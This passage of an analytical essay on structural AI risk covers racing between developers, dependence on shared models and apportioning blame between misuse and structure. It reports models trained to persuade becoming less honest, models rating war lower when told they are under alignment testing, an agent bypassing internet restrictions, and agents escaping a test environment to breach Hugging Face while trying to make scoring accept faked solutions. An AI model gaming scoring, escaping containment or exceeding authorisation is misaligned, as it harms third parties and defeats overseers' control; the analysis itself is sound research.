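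Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both describe only feedback that worsens the danger, and portray a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He doubts that people would wait for the harm to arrive, because they also react to what they expect. Customers who believe their bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect to become unnecessary may organise years before it happens.

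This is a strong objection to any forecast of smooth change, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest and explain why it might become less effective. Jedlička still expects major conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist. Political resistance might therefore prevent gradual disempowerment but still lead to violence.

The dispute with Davidson is partly about what counts as aligned AI. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems can follow their instructions and still serve institutions whose interests have drifted from people's. If Davidson is right, a large part of the apparent structural risk belongs to other categories. One of Kulveit's group has also said, in an online discussion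 of their paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, that the process it describes matters partly because it would make an AI takeover more likely.

Davidson finds one version of this scenario coherent. In it, about 20 frontier developers and several groups of countries compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. People come to accept AI using some resources for its own purposes. Those who are cautious deploy less AI and launch fewer companies, so they control a shrinking share of the economy. The AI does not seek power but is still somewhat misaligned. Davidson considers this misalignment unstable, because AI systems could spend years working to correct it.

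### Would adoption take decades?

People would have more time to respond if institutions adopted AI slowly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan says that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes four stages of AI development and adoption. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Progress in capabilities does not remove the obstacles to organisational and legal change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

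They also warn against treating access to AI as adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Most American doctors reported using AI, but often for mundane tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 per cent the year before.

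A survey cited in the original essay found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. By May 2026 adoption had reached 62 per cent, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. Nearly 90 per cent of users used the tools every week, but only a quarter of users, or about 16 per cent of everyone surveyed, used them every day. Some surveys found use at work approaching 50 per cent, while another found a decline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but the evidence for whole economies is early and mixed.

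These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim of a gap between trying AI and depending on it, but they are much weaker evidence that the gap will last for decades. If the surveys are comparable, adoption grew by 22 percentage points in 21 months, and two years of data are too few to infer a forty-year trend. The number of people who use a chatbot is also a poor guide to how many decisions a bank or ministry has handed to AI, because a few organisations could automate important decisions while most individuals used AI only occasionally.

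Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, though they expect outside obstacles to remain even then. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, rejects their view of AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of adoption, gradual disempowerment could still happen, because forty years of competition could remove people from the economy as thoroughly as ten. Slow adoption would reduce the risk only if governments used the extra years to protect people's influence.

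### When many institutions rely on the same models

Dependence could cause a much faster disaster if many institutions used the same few models. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1 per cent chance a year of failing because its lending model makes a ruinous mistake. If the banks use ten independent models, the chance that at least one fails is about 9.6 per cent, and the chance that all ten fail together is negligible. If they share a model, the chance of any failure drops to 1 per cent, but if one bank fails, all ten do. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, 0.1 a year. Each bank may therefore be right to buy the best model, even though the system becomes more fragile when all of them do.

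The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from major economies, discussed this possibility in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its main concerns included AI systems that make many investors behave alike and reliance on a few suppliers. In a 2025 follow-up, the board found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI.

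The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024. Three-quarters used AI, and when firms named their model suppliers, the three most common accounted for 44 per cent of mentions. Only 2 per cent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions, so people would usually have had some chance to notice a faulty model's errors before acting on them. That protection will weaken if firms let AI make more decisions on its own.

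In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that traders with similar models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, driving prices down further. It also considered the possibility that a trading system might learn that it makes more money in a crisis and then, without being instructed to, act in ways that make one more likely.

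Shared software has already caused failures of this kind outside finance. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The fault was accidental and did not involve AI. Most organisations recovered within days, and the event was far from a catastrophe.

A financial collapse or a cyberattack on banks would probably kill few people directly. Losing electricity is more dangerous because water, hospitals and communications depend on it. In the North American blackout of 2003, a software fault left grid operators unaware of failing power lines, and about 50 million people lost electricity. Engineers restored most of the supply within about two days.

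Such recoveries depend on people who can work without the failed system. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people lose skills they no longer practise, and asked what would happen if nobody could repair an AI system that had failed. If operators could no longer run a grid without the faulty model, and neighbouring grids used the same one, an outage could last long enough for people to run out of clean water and medicine.

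## What evidence is there that competition and AI adoption already cause harm?

The case for structural risk has so far rested mostly on game theory, historical comparisons and hypothetical examples. More direct evidence comes from experiments with language models, AI companies' decisions and markets where software already makes many of the choices. All of this evidence concerns events far smaller than a catastrophe, and some of it shows only that a mechanism works, for instance that a model trained to win customers becomes less honest. We would need more evidence to show that the mechanism has harmed people, and still more to show that it has made mass death or a permanent loss of human control more likely.

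### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models become less honest when developers train them to please an audience. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing messages. A simulated audience of 20 people with different biographies, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on the messages and chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winners. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items per task, and used a larger model, GPT-4o, to look for false or harmful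 content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the original model | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
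| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the other two comparisons, one for each method, Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training.

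The figures in the paper's abstract sound more dramatic. Its "188.6% more disinformation" on social media refers to Qwen, for which the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The abstract also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 per cent increase in disinformation.

Many of the falsehoods were minor. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and one post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78.

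Experiments with a simulated audience can show what a model learns when its only reward is approval from people who cannot check the facts, but not how often real customers would reward a lie. El and Zou showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to real people, at least for sales. It doesn't establish that they preferred the false pitches, and El and Zou accept that real users might recognise fabricated claims and punish them.

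The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with demographic details such as age and income, populism and misleading sales claims increased again. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of competition, because it did not test whether competition forces companies to train their models this way. A monopolist that trained its model to maximise sales might get the same result. AI companies can also refuse to allow such training. OpenAI's safeguards rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election material through OpenAI's own service, though El and Zou found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

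The study therefore demonstrates part of the mechanism Hendrycks describes, in which selection for success produces traits that nobody asked for. But it harmed no one, and slightly less honest advertisements are a much smaller problem than a system that people cannot control.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several experiments test what might happen if governments relied on AI in a military crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, each announcing an intention and then choosing an action that could differ from it. No model made a concession or withdrew, though some reduced their level of violence. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

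Restraint was also a disadvantage in the game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline. Its opponents escalated because they predicted that it would hold back, and it lost all of those games against other models. In games with a deadline it became willing to use nuclear weapons, and its win rate rose to 75 per cent. This resembles the racing argument, in which a cautious player loses to a reckless one. But the rules produced a winner in every game, even though both sides would lose a real nuclear war.

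AI players in war games can behave very differently under different rules. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The AI players avoided war when they set their own aims, and did so again when League and Dawson gave one side additional tactical nuclear weapons. The game ended in nuclear strikes only when that side received an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson report that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games.

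League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the model's character, cause escalation. If so, a more peaceful model would help little as long as governments gave it the same goals, as a structural explanation would predict. However, they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also make any move, while Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

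A much larger study found that models were less likely to choose nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Google's Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

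The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The study tested single decisions, so it cannot show how a crisis would develop once an opponent responded.

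Tests of this kind may make models look more peaceful than they are. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's own average fell too. The factor with the most influence on the ratings also changed, from the chance of victory in 17 models to civilian deaths in 12.

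Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. The added sentence mentions human values, so it may have worked partly as an instruction to consider them. Still, a defence ministry that announced its tests to a model in this way could approve one that gave more aggressive advice once deployed.

These experiments show how models respond to a crisis, but they provide little evidence about competition itself. A tendency to escalate could be a fault in the model. It would become a structural problem if governments adopted such models anyway because they feared making decisions more slowly than their rivals. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will remain in control of nuclear weapons, so for now the more realistic danger is that AI influences the assessments and options that leaders receive. None of the four studies provides evidence that AI has escalated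 a real crisis.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that promise for reasons that closely follow the racing argument. If one developer paused and others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

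The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected such pressure, not because a particular rival had overtaken it. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which expecting a close race is enough to reduce safety.

In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons that have less to do with competitors. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold for biological risk, which weakened its case for joint action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some safeguards in the old policy, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. A company without rivals would still face the last problem but would have more time to solve it.

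Anthropic has kept a narrower commitment. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor near that level can show that its own risks are under control and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. The commitment therefore doesn't apply in a close race against a less careful rival, where the danger is greatest according to the racing argument.

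Critics treat the change as proof that voluntary promises fail under pressure. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some conclude no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any safeguard already in use. A company's explanation of its own motives is also weak evidence, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that a promise had become burdensome.

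Other developers have allowed themselves similar flexibility. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Such clauses make one company's safeguards depend on the behaviour of the least careful company, but an unused clause is not evidence that safeguards have weakened.

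Influence between companies can also improve safety. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first safety policy in 2023, and that these policies helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. If that is right, one company's behaviour changed what its rivals did, which counts against a strong structural view that a single actor's decisions make little difference.

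Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge is more directly linked to catastrophe than either set of experiments, because the pledge was meant to prevent one. How much risk the withdrawal adds depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge in a close race.

### The pauses of 2026

Later in the year, developers did hold back. In July, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

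OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. In internal tests, it had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

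These decisions refute the simplest form of the racing argument, in which every company always hurries. They fit the two-company example better, where care becomes worthwhile once a company expects to lose enough from a disaster. OpenAI paused training after its agents had caused serious incidents, when another one could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. A long pause before any incident would be better evidence of restraint. The shelved release comes closest to that, because OpenAI gave up income from a planned product in response to a test result.

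Not all of OpenAI's rivals waited when it paused in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same week, and Google announced its next frontier model a few days later. This is what we would expect if the racing argument is right, although neither company had an obvious reason to stop because of a fault in a competitor's system.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is part of the same campaign for a slower pace. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary,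 even though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Anthropic acted alone on the measure that slows it little compared with its rivals, but left the measure that would set it back more, a slower pace, to a joint agreement. This supports the claim in the racing argument that companies find it hard to slow down alone, but it also suggests that they might accept a limit that applied to everyone. Calls for a slowdown show that people who run these companies regard the pressure as real. They don't prove good intentions, since a leading company could gain from rules that hold back its competitors.

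The pauses themselves are evidence of prevention rather than harm. Those whose length is known lasted weeks, and a delay of a few weeks sets a company back much less than a year's delay would. So they don't show whether a developer would stay behind its competitors for as long as it took to solve a difficult safety problem.

### Conversations that distort a user's judgement

If reliance on AI is already weakening people's control over their lives, their conversations with chatbots might show signs of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looks for signs that a conversation could distort a user's view of reality, and for factors that make this more likely, such as the user being vulnerable or treating the chatbot as an authority.

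Severe cases were rare. By the study's estimates, about one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which would amount to about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. Software development and similar technical work made up around 40 per cent of the conversations and carried little risk.

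These figures are for potential distortion. The study found lower rates of distortion that seemed to have actually happened, and a transcript can't show what a person went on to believe or do. The figures also cover only one week of use of one company's product. A separate analysis of historical trends in the same study found that potentially disempowering conversations had become more common, but it doesn't show that competition caused the increase.

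The study is evidence of possible harm to individuals, which is different from gradual disempowerment. A society could lose control of its economy even if every chatbot gave excellent personal advice, and it could keep its elections, wages and courts despite many cases of delusion.

### Young workers

The labour market offers a closer test, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as employers stop needing them. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. The gap is substantial, but they do not find that AI is displacing workers generally.

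In an earlier Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations with official records. They found no significant change in earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

Both findings could be correct. The Danish data are older and mostly describe people who already had jobs. If employers kept their experienced staff but hired fewer beginners, average earnings would stay the same while young people struggled to find work. The American gap could also have other causes. Many exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards.

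If AI is responsible, thousands of separate business decisions have harmed young workers, and no single employer could have prevented it. Fewer junior jobs could also mean fewer experts later to check what AI systems do. But this is very far from the earlier example in which wages fall from 60 to 10 per cent of national income. A shortage of jobs for one age group would become a step towards disempowerment only if it spread to most workers and reduced their power to strike, bargain or vote effectively.

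### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Pricing software provides better evidence that automated systems can produce an outcome no one planned. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually returned to the higher price, which made the original cut unprofitable.

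Something similar may have happened at German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) identified stations that had probably adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how they set prices. In areas with two stations, profit margins rose only when both adopted the software, which is hard to explain by better forecasting alone.

Here the mechanism caused measurable harm, because drivers paid more. But the example fits the structural view awkwardly, because a single station could have kept margins down in its area by refusing the software. The harm also came from too little competition, whereas a race between AI developers is dangerous because there is too much. In both cases each company follows its own interests and the public is harmed, but higher petrol prices do not lead towards mass death.

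### The flash crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is still the closest historical example of automated systems combining to cause a sudden disaster. American market regulators reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). An investment fund used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the US stock market. The algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time.

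High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased trading volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster even though there were few real buyers. Prices fell sharply. The contracts stopped falling after the exchange's safety system automatically suspended trading in them for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

Each program did roughly what its owner intended, and the interaction between them caused the crash, so it is a good example of how structural harm happens. Some investors lost money on trades at absurd prices. But American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that contributed to the fall, and he pleaded guilty to market manipulation. Economists disagree about how much his orders mattered, so the standard example of a structural failure may also involve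 some misuse.

The crash is mixed evidence about catastrophic risk. It shows that automated systems can do damage faster than people can understand it, but also that a very simple safeguard can stop them. Regulators afterwards introduced automatic limits on the price movements of individual shares. Exchanges could cancel trades and reopen the next morning, but nobody could undo a war or a power grid failure that way.

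### What would count against the structural view

The structural view is hard to test if its supporters can make it fit every outcome. They can blame competition when a developer hurries and still say, when one pauses, that the pause was too short or came too late. The view is more useful if they say in advance which outcomes would count against it.

The clearest test of the argument about racing would be a long and expensive delay. If a leading developer held back a model for a year because of a danger that had not yet harmed anyone, lost customers as a result, and still kept its safeguards in place, that would show that a company can resist competitive pressure. If rivals then slowed down too, without a law or agreement requiring it, that would be strong evidence against the claim that one actor's restraint changes little. It would also count against the argument if a competitor released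 a dangerous model without safeguards and companies whose policies let them relax their own safeguards in response chose not to.

Researchers could follow up El and Zou's experiment, which used a simulated audience, by training models on the choices of real customers who had time to use the product and complain. If the most successful models were also the most honest, competition would be selecting for a trait that people want. If they were the least honest, that would be stronger evidence for the structural view than any result from a simulated audience.

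We can test the argument about dependence by checking whether people keep their influence after AI has taken over much of their work. The structural view would look much weaker if three things held in countries where AI did most of the work in large industries: workers' share of income stayed near its present level, governments still conceded to strikers and left office after losing elections, and institutions regularly took decisions back from AI systems that performed badly. Seeing these things today is only weak evidence against the structural view, because most institutions still need people.

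## Can misuse and structural causes be separated?

Malicious people and structural pressures can contribute to the same catastrophe, as in the earlier example of a terrorist who used a model that its developer had released under pressure from a rival. Even clear evidence that competition causes harm would therefore not settle how much of a catastrophe to blame on it. To compare the two causes, we need a rule for dividing the blame.

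### How each cause increases the other

Competition helps attackers by giving them capable models sooner. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, discusses developers who publish a model's code and trained parameters. Openness is a strong norm in software, and supporters argue that closed models would concentrate power in a few companies. But criminals and hostile states get the model at the same time as everyone else and can remove its safeguards. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, write that a desire for recognition or a requirement to publish research can also spread dangerous models this way.

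*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a common view that open-weight models are three to six months behind the best closed ones. If that gap stays the same and a race leads developers to a dangerous capability a year earlier, attackers also get it a year earlier, even if the leading developers never release their own models' weights.

Dependence on AI increases the damage an attack can do. In the earlier example of ten banks sharing one lending model, an attacker who found a flaw in the model could harm all ten. Malicious software can also spread well beyond its target, as the NotPetya worm did in 2017. The effects of racing and dependence multiply, so if racing doubles an attack's chance of success and dependence triples the damage, the same attackers making the same number of attempts cause six times as much expected harm.

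Fear of attackers can in turn strengthen the race. Kilian describes how China removed barriers between civilian and military research, which increased American distrust. The United States then restricted China's access to advanced chips, which encouraged a black market and faster Chinese chip production. Each government could call its own steps defensive.

The same fear can justify concentrated control. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models on national security grounds and later lifted the restrictions, according to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*. Such restrictions may keep a dangerous model away from terrorists. But if only a few officials and executives can use the most powerful AI, fewer people can stop them from abusing it.

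### Dividing the blame

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of a catastrophe over some period depends on whether there are malicious actors and whether developers are racing:

| | No racing | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious actors | 1% | 6% |
| Malicious actors | 3% | 10% |

If both causes are present, the risk is 10 per cent. Removing malice alone lowers it by 4 percentage points, to 6 per cent, and removing racing alone lowers it by 7, to 3 per cent. These reductions add up to 11 points, but removing both causes lowers the risk by only 9, to 1 per cent.

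The sum is too high because it counts 2 points twice. Malice alone adds 2 points to the original 1 per cent, and racing alone adds 5. Another 2 points appear only when both causes are present, for instance when a terrorist uses a model that nobody would have released without a race. Removing either cause prevents that attack, so the risk reduction from removing each one includes those 2 points.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting by averaging each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes can be added:

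| Order | Added by malice | Added by racing |
|---|---|---|
| Malice first, then racing | 2 | 7 |
| Racing first, then malice | 4 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 6 |

The averages add up to 9 because the method splits the 2 shared points equally. The equal split is a convention, and nothing about the catastrophe shows that each cause should be assigned half.

Racing contributes 3 points more risk than misuse whether we measure each cause by adding it alone (5 against 2), by removing it (7 against 4) or by averaging the two results (6 against 3). With two causes, these methods always give the same difference. But the ratio changes from 2.5 to 1.75 to 2, so a claim that racing is "twice as dangerous" depends on the method. If we include misalignment as a third cause, the methods can also disagree about which cause is largest.

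Another common rule counts every catastrophe that a malicious person sets off as misuse, and it can reverse the order even with two causes. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent with neither cause, 2 per cent with malice alone, 3 per cent with racing alone and 10 per cent with both. The Shapley value is 4 points for malice and 5 for racing. But removing malice would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 3. If malicious people set off all of the catastrophes this would prevent, misuse gets 7 points under this rule and racing only 2, because every catastrophe that needed both causes counts as misuse.

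Anyone who says that one cause is larger therefore has to state the counting rule. They also have to define "no racing", since a world with no competition at all is very different from one where developers spend an extra year on safety tests. We live in a world with both causes, so the other three numbers can only be estimates for worlds that nobody has observed.

### Coups, repression and war

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group, such as a head of state and a few allies or the leaders of an AI company, could use AI to seize power. AI that replaced soldiers and officials would make this easier, especially if it were built to obey one leader or had a hidden loyalty. A group with exclusive access to the most capable AI would have a further advantage.

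A coup is deliberate, so it looks like misuse. But competition may have created the opportunity, for example if an army replaced soldiers with machines because its rivals did, or if a race left one company far ahead. The result of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test depends on how many people have the opportunity. If only one leader could seize power, replacing that leader with someone who had better motives would prevent the coup. If twelve leaders could, and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 22 per cent. Replacing one of them with someone completely trustworthy would lower it only to about 20 per cent. By their test, the risk would then be largely structural, even though every attempt would be deliberate.

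State repression raises a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as malicious use, but Clarke and Whittlestone list the loss of privacy among the harms that need no malicious intent, because AI makes surveillance more useful to anyone who builds it. Both descriptions could apply to the same cameras if one government installed them to catch thieves and a later one used them to find protesters. The second government would be responsible for the repression, but it could act quickly and cheaply because the first had already installed the cameras.

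War is even harder to classify when both sides claim to be defending themselves. In a discussion of Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Steven Byrnes imagines generals in two countries who each order an AI to win the war. Both systems obey, and the fighting kills everyone. Byrnes says this is neither misuse nor an accident. Krueger replies that even the idea of an intended result becomes unclear here, because nobody who built the systems wanted human extinction.

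A claim of self-defence may also be false. Misuse is a reasonable description if one government wanted conquest and lied about it, because different leaders might have kept the peace. It fits less well if both governments honestly feared a first strike, since replacing either one might have changed little. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need to know what the leaders believed, but leaders have good reasons to hide this, and after a nuclear war there might be nobody left to examine the records.

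### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test because nobody involved appears to have wanted it. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit security flaws when AI agents running on these models left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, and 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The intrusion was serious but far from catastrophic.

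Misuse explains very little about what caused the attack on Hugging Face. No human told the agents to carry it out, and OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could make it accept faked solutions.

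Concern about misuse did affect the response. Leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face reconstruct the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Nvidia and its allies took this as evidence that defenders need open models. Dario Amodei replied that such models may help attackers more in fields where attackers already have a strong advantage. The breach shows that a safeguard against misuse can hinder defenders, but it can't show whether the safeguard prevents more harm than it causes.

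**Misalignment** explains the agents' behaviour better. Some models had received rewards in training after using methods OpenAI did not intend, which can teach a model to use them again. The test also included problems that may have been impossible, and OpenAI gave the agents a lot of time and computing power to work on them. Of the problems the agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent were among the hardest 22 per cent. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

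An essay in Breakthrough Journal rejects this interpretation. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and attributes their behavior to training that rewarded cheating, impossible tasks, a poorly secured environment and the decision to disable standard safeguards. The essay calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people use the word for both models that follow harmful instructions and models that ignore harmless ones. It considers human misuse a far more obvious risk. But a system can pursue a goal its developers did not intend without being conscious or having a will. The essay's own account, in which training rewarded cheating and the agents then cheated elsewhere, describes well how such a goal could develop.

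Structural causes might explain why OpenAI let the test continue. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. This account comes from a New York Times report, reproduced in part in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

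The executives' reply is the most direct evidence that commercial pressure contributed, but the employees spoke anonymously, and a release date does not prove a race. A company without competitors might set tight deadlines because it wants revenue. David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI before he resigned, blames a culture of fixing problems only after they appear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He says the company moved too fast for him to change this from inside. His criticism could support either explanation, since a poor safety culture may be one company's fault or a result of pressure on all companies.

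Others hold OpenAI's management responsible. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may help the company build its defence (*Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*). California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach was foreseeable because the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough oversight (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but disclosed only 27 cases publicly (SGGP, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*). OpenAI says it has since tightened its controls.

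If a more careful company in the same position would have stopped the test, negligence is a better explanation than structure. Stopping it on 27 June might well have prevented this breach. But Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Similar failures at three companies suggest a shared cause, which could be competitive pressure or similar methods of training and testing. To tell which, we would need to know whether these companies would have tested their models more carefully without rivals.

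### Would every risk count as structural?

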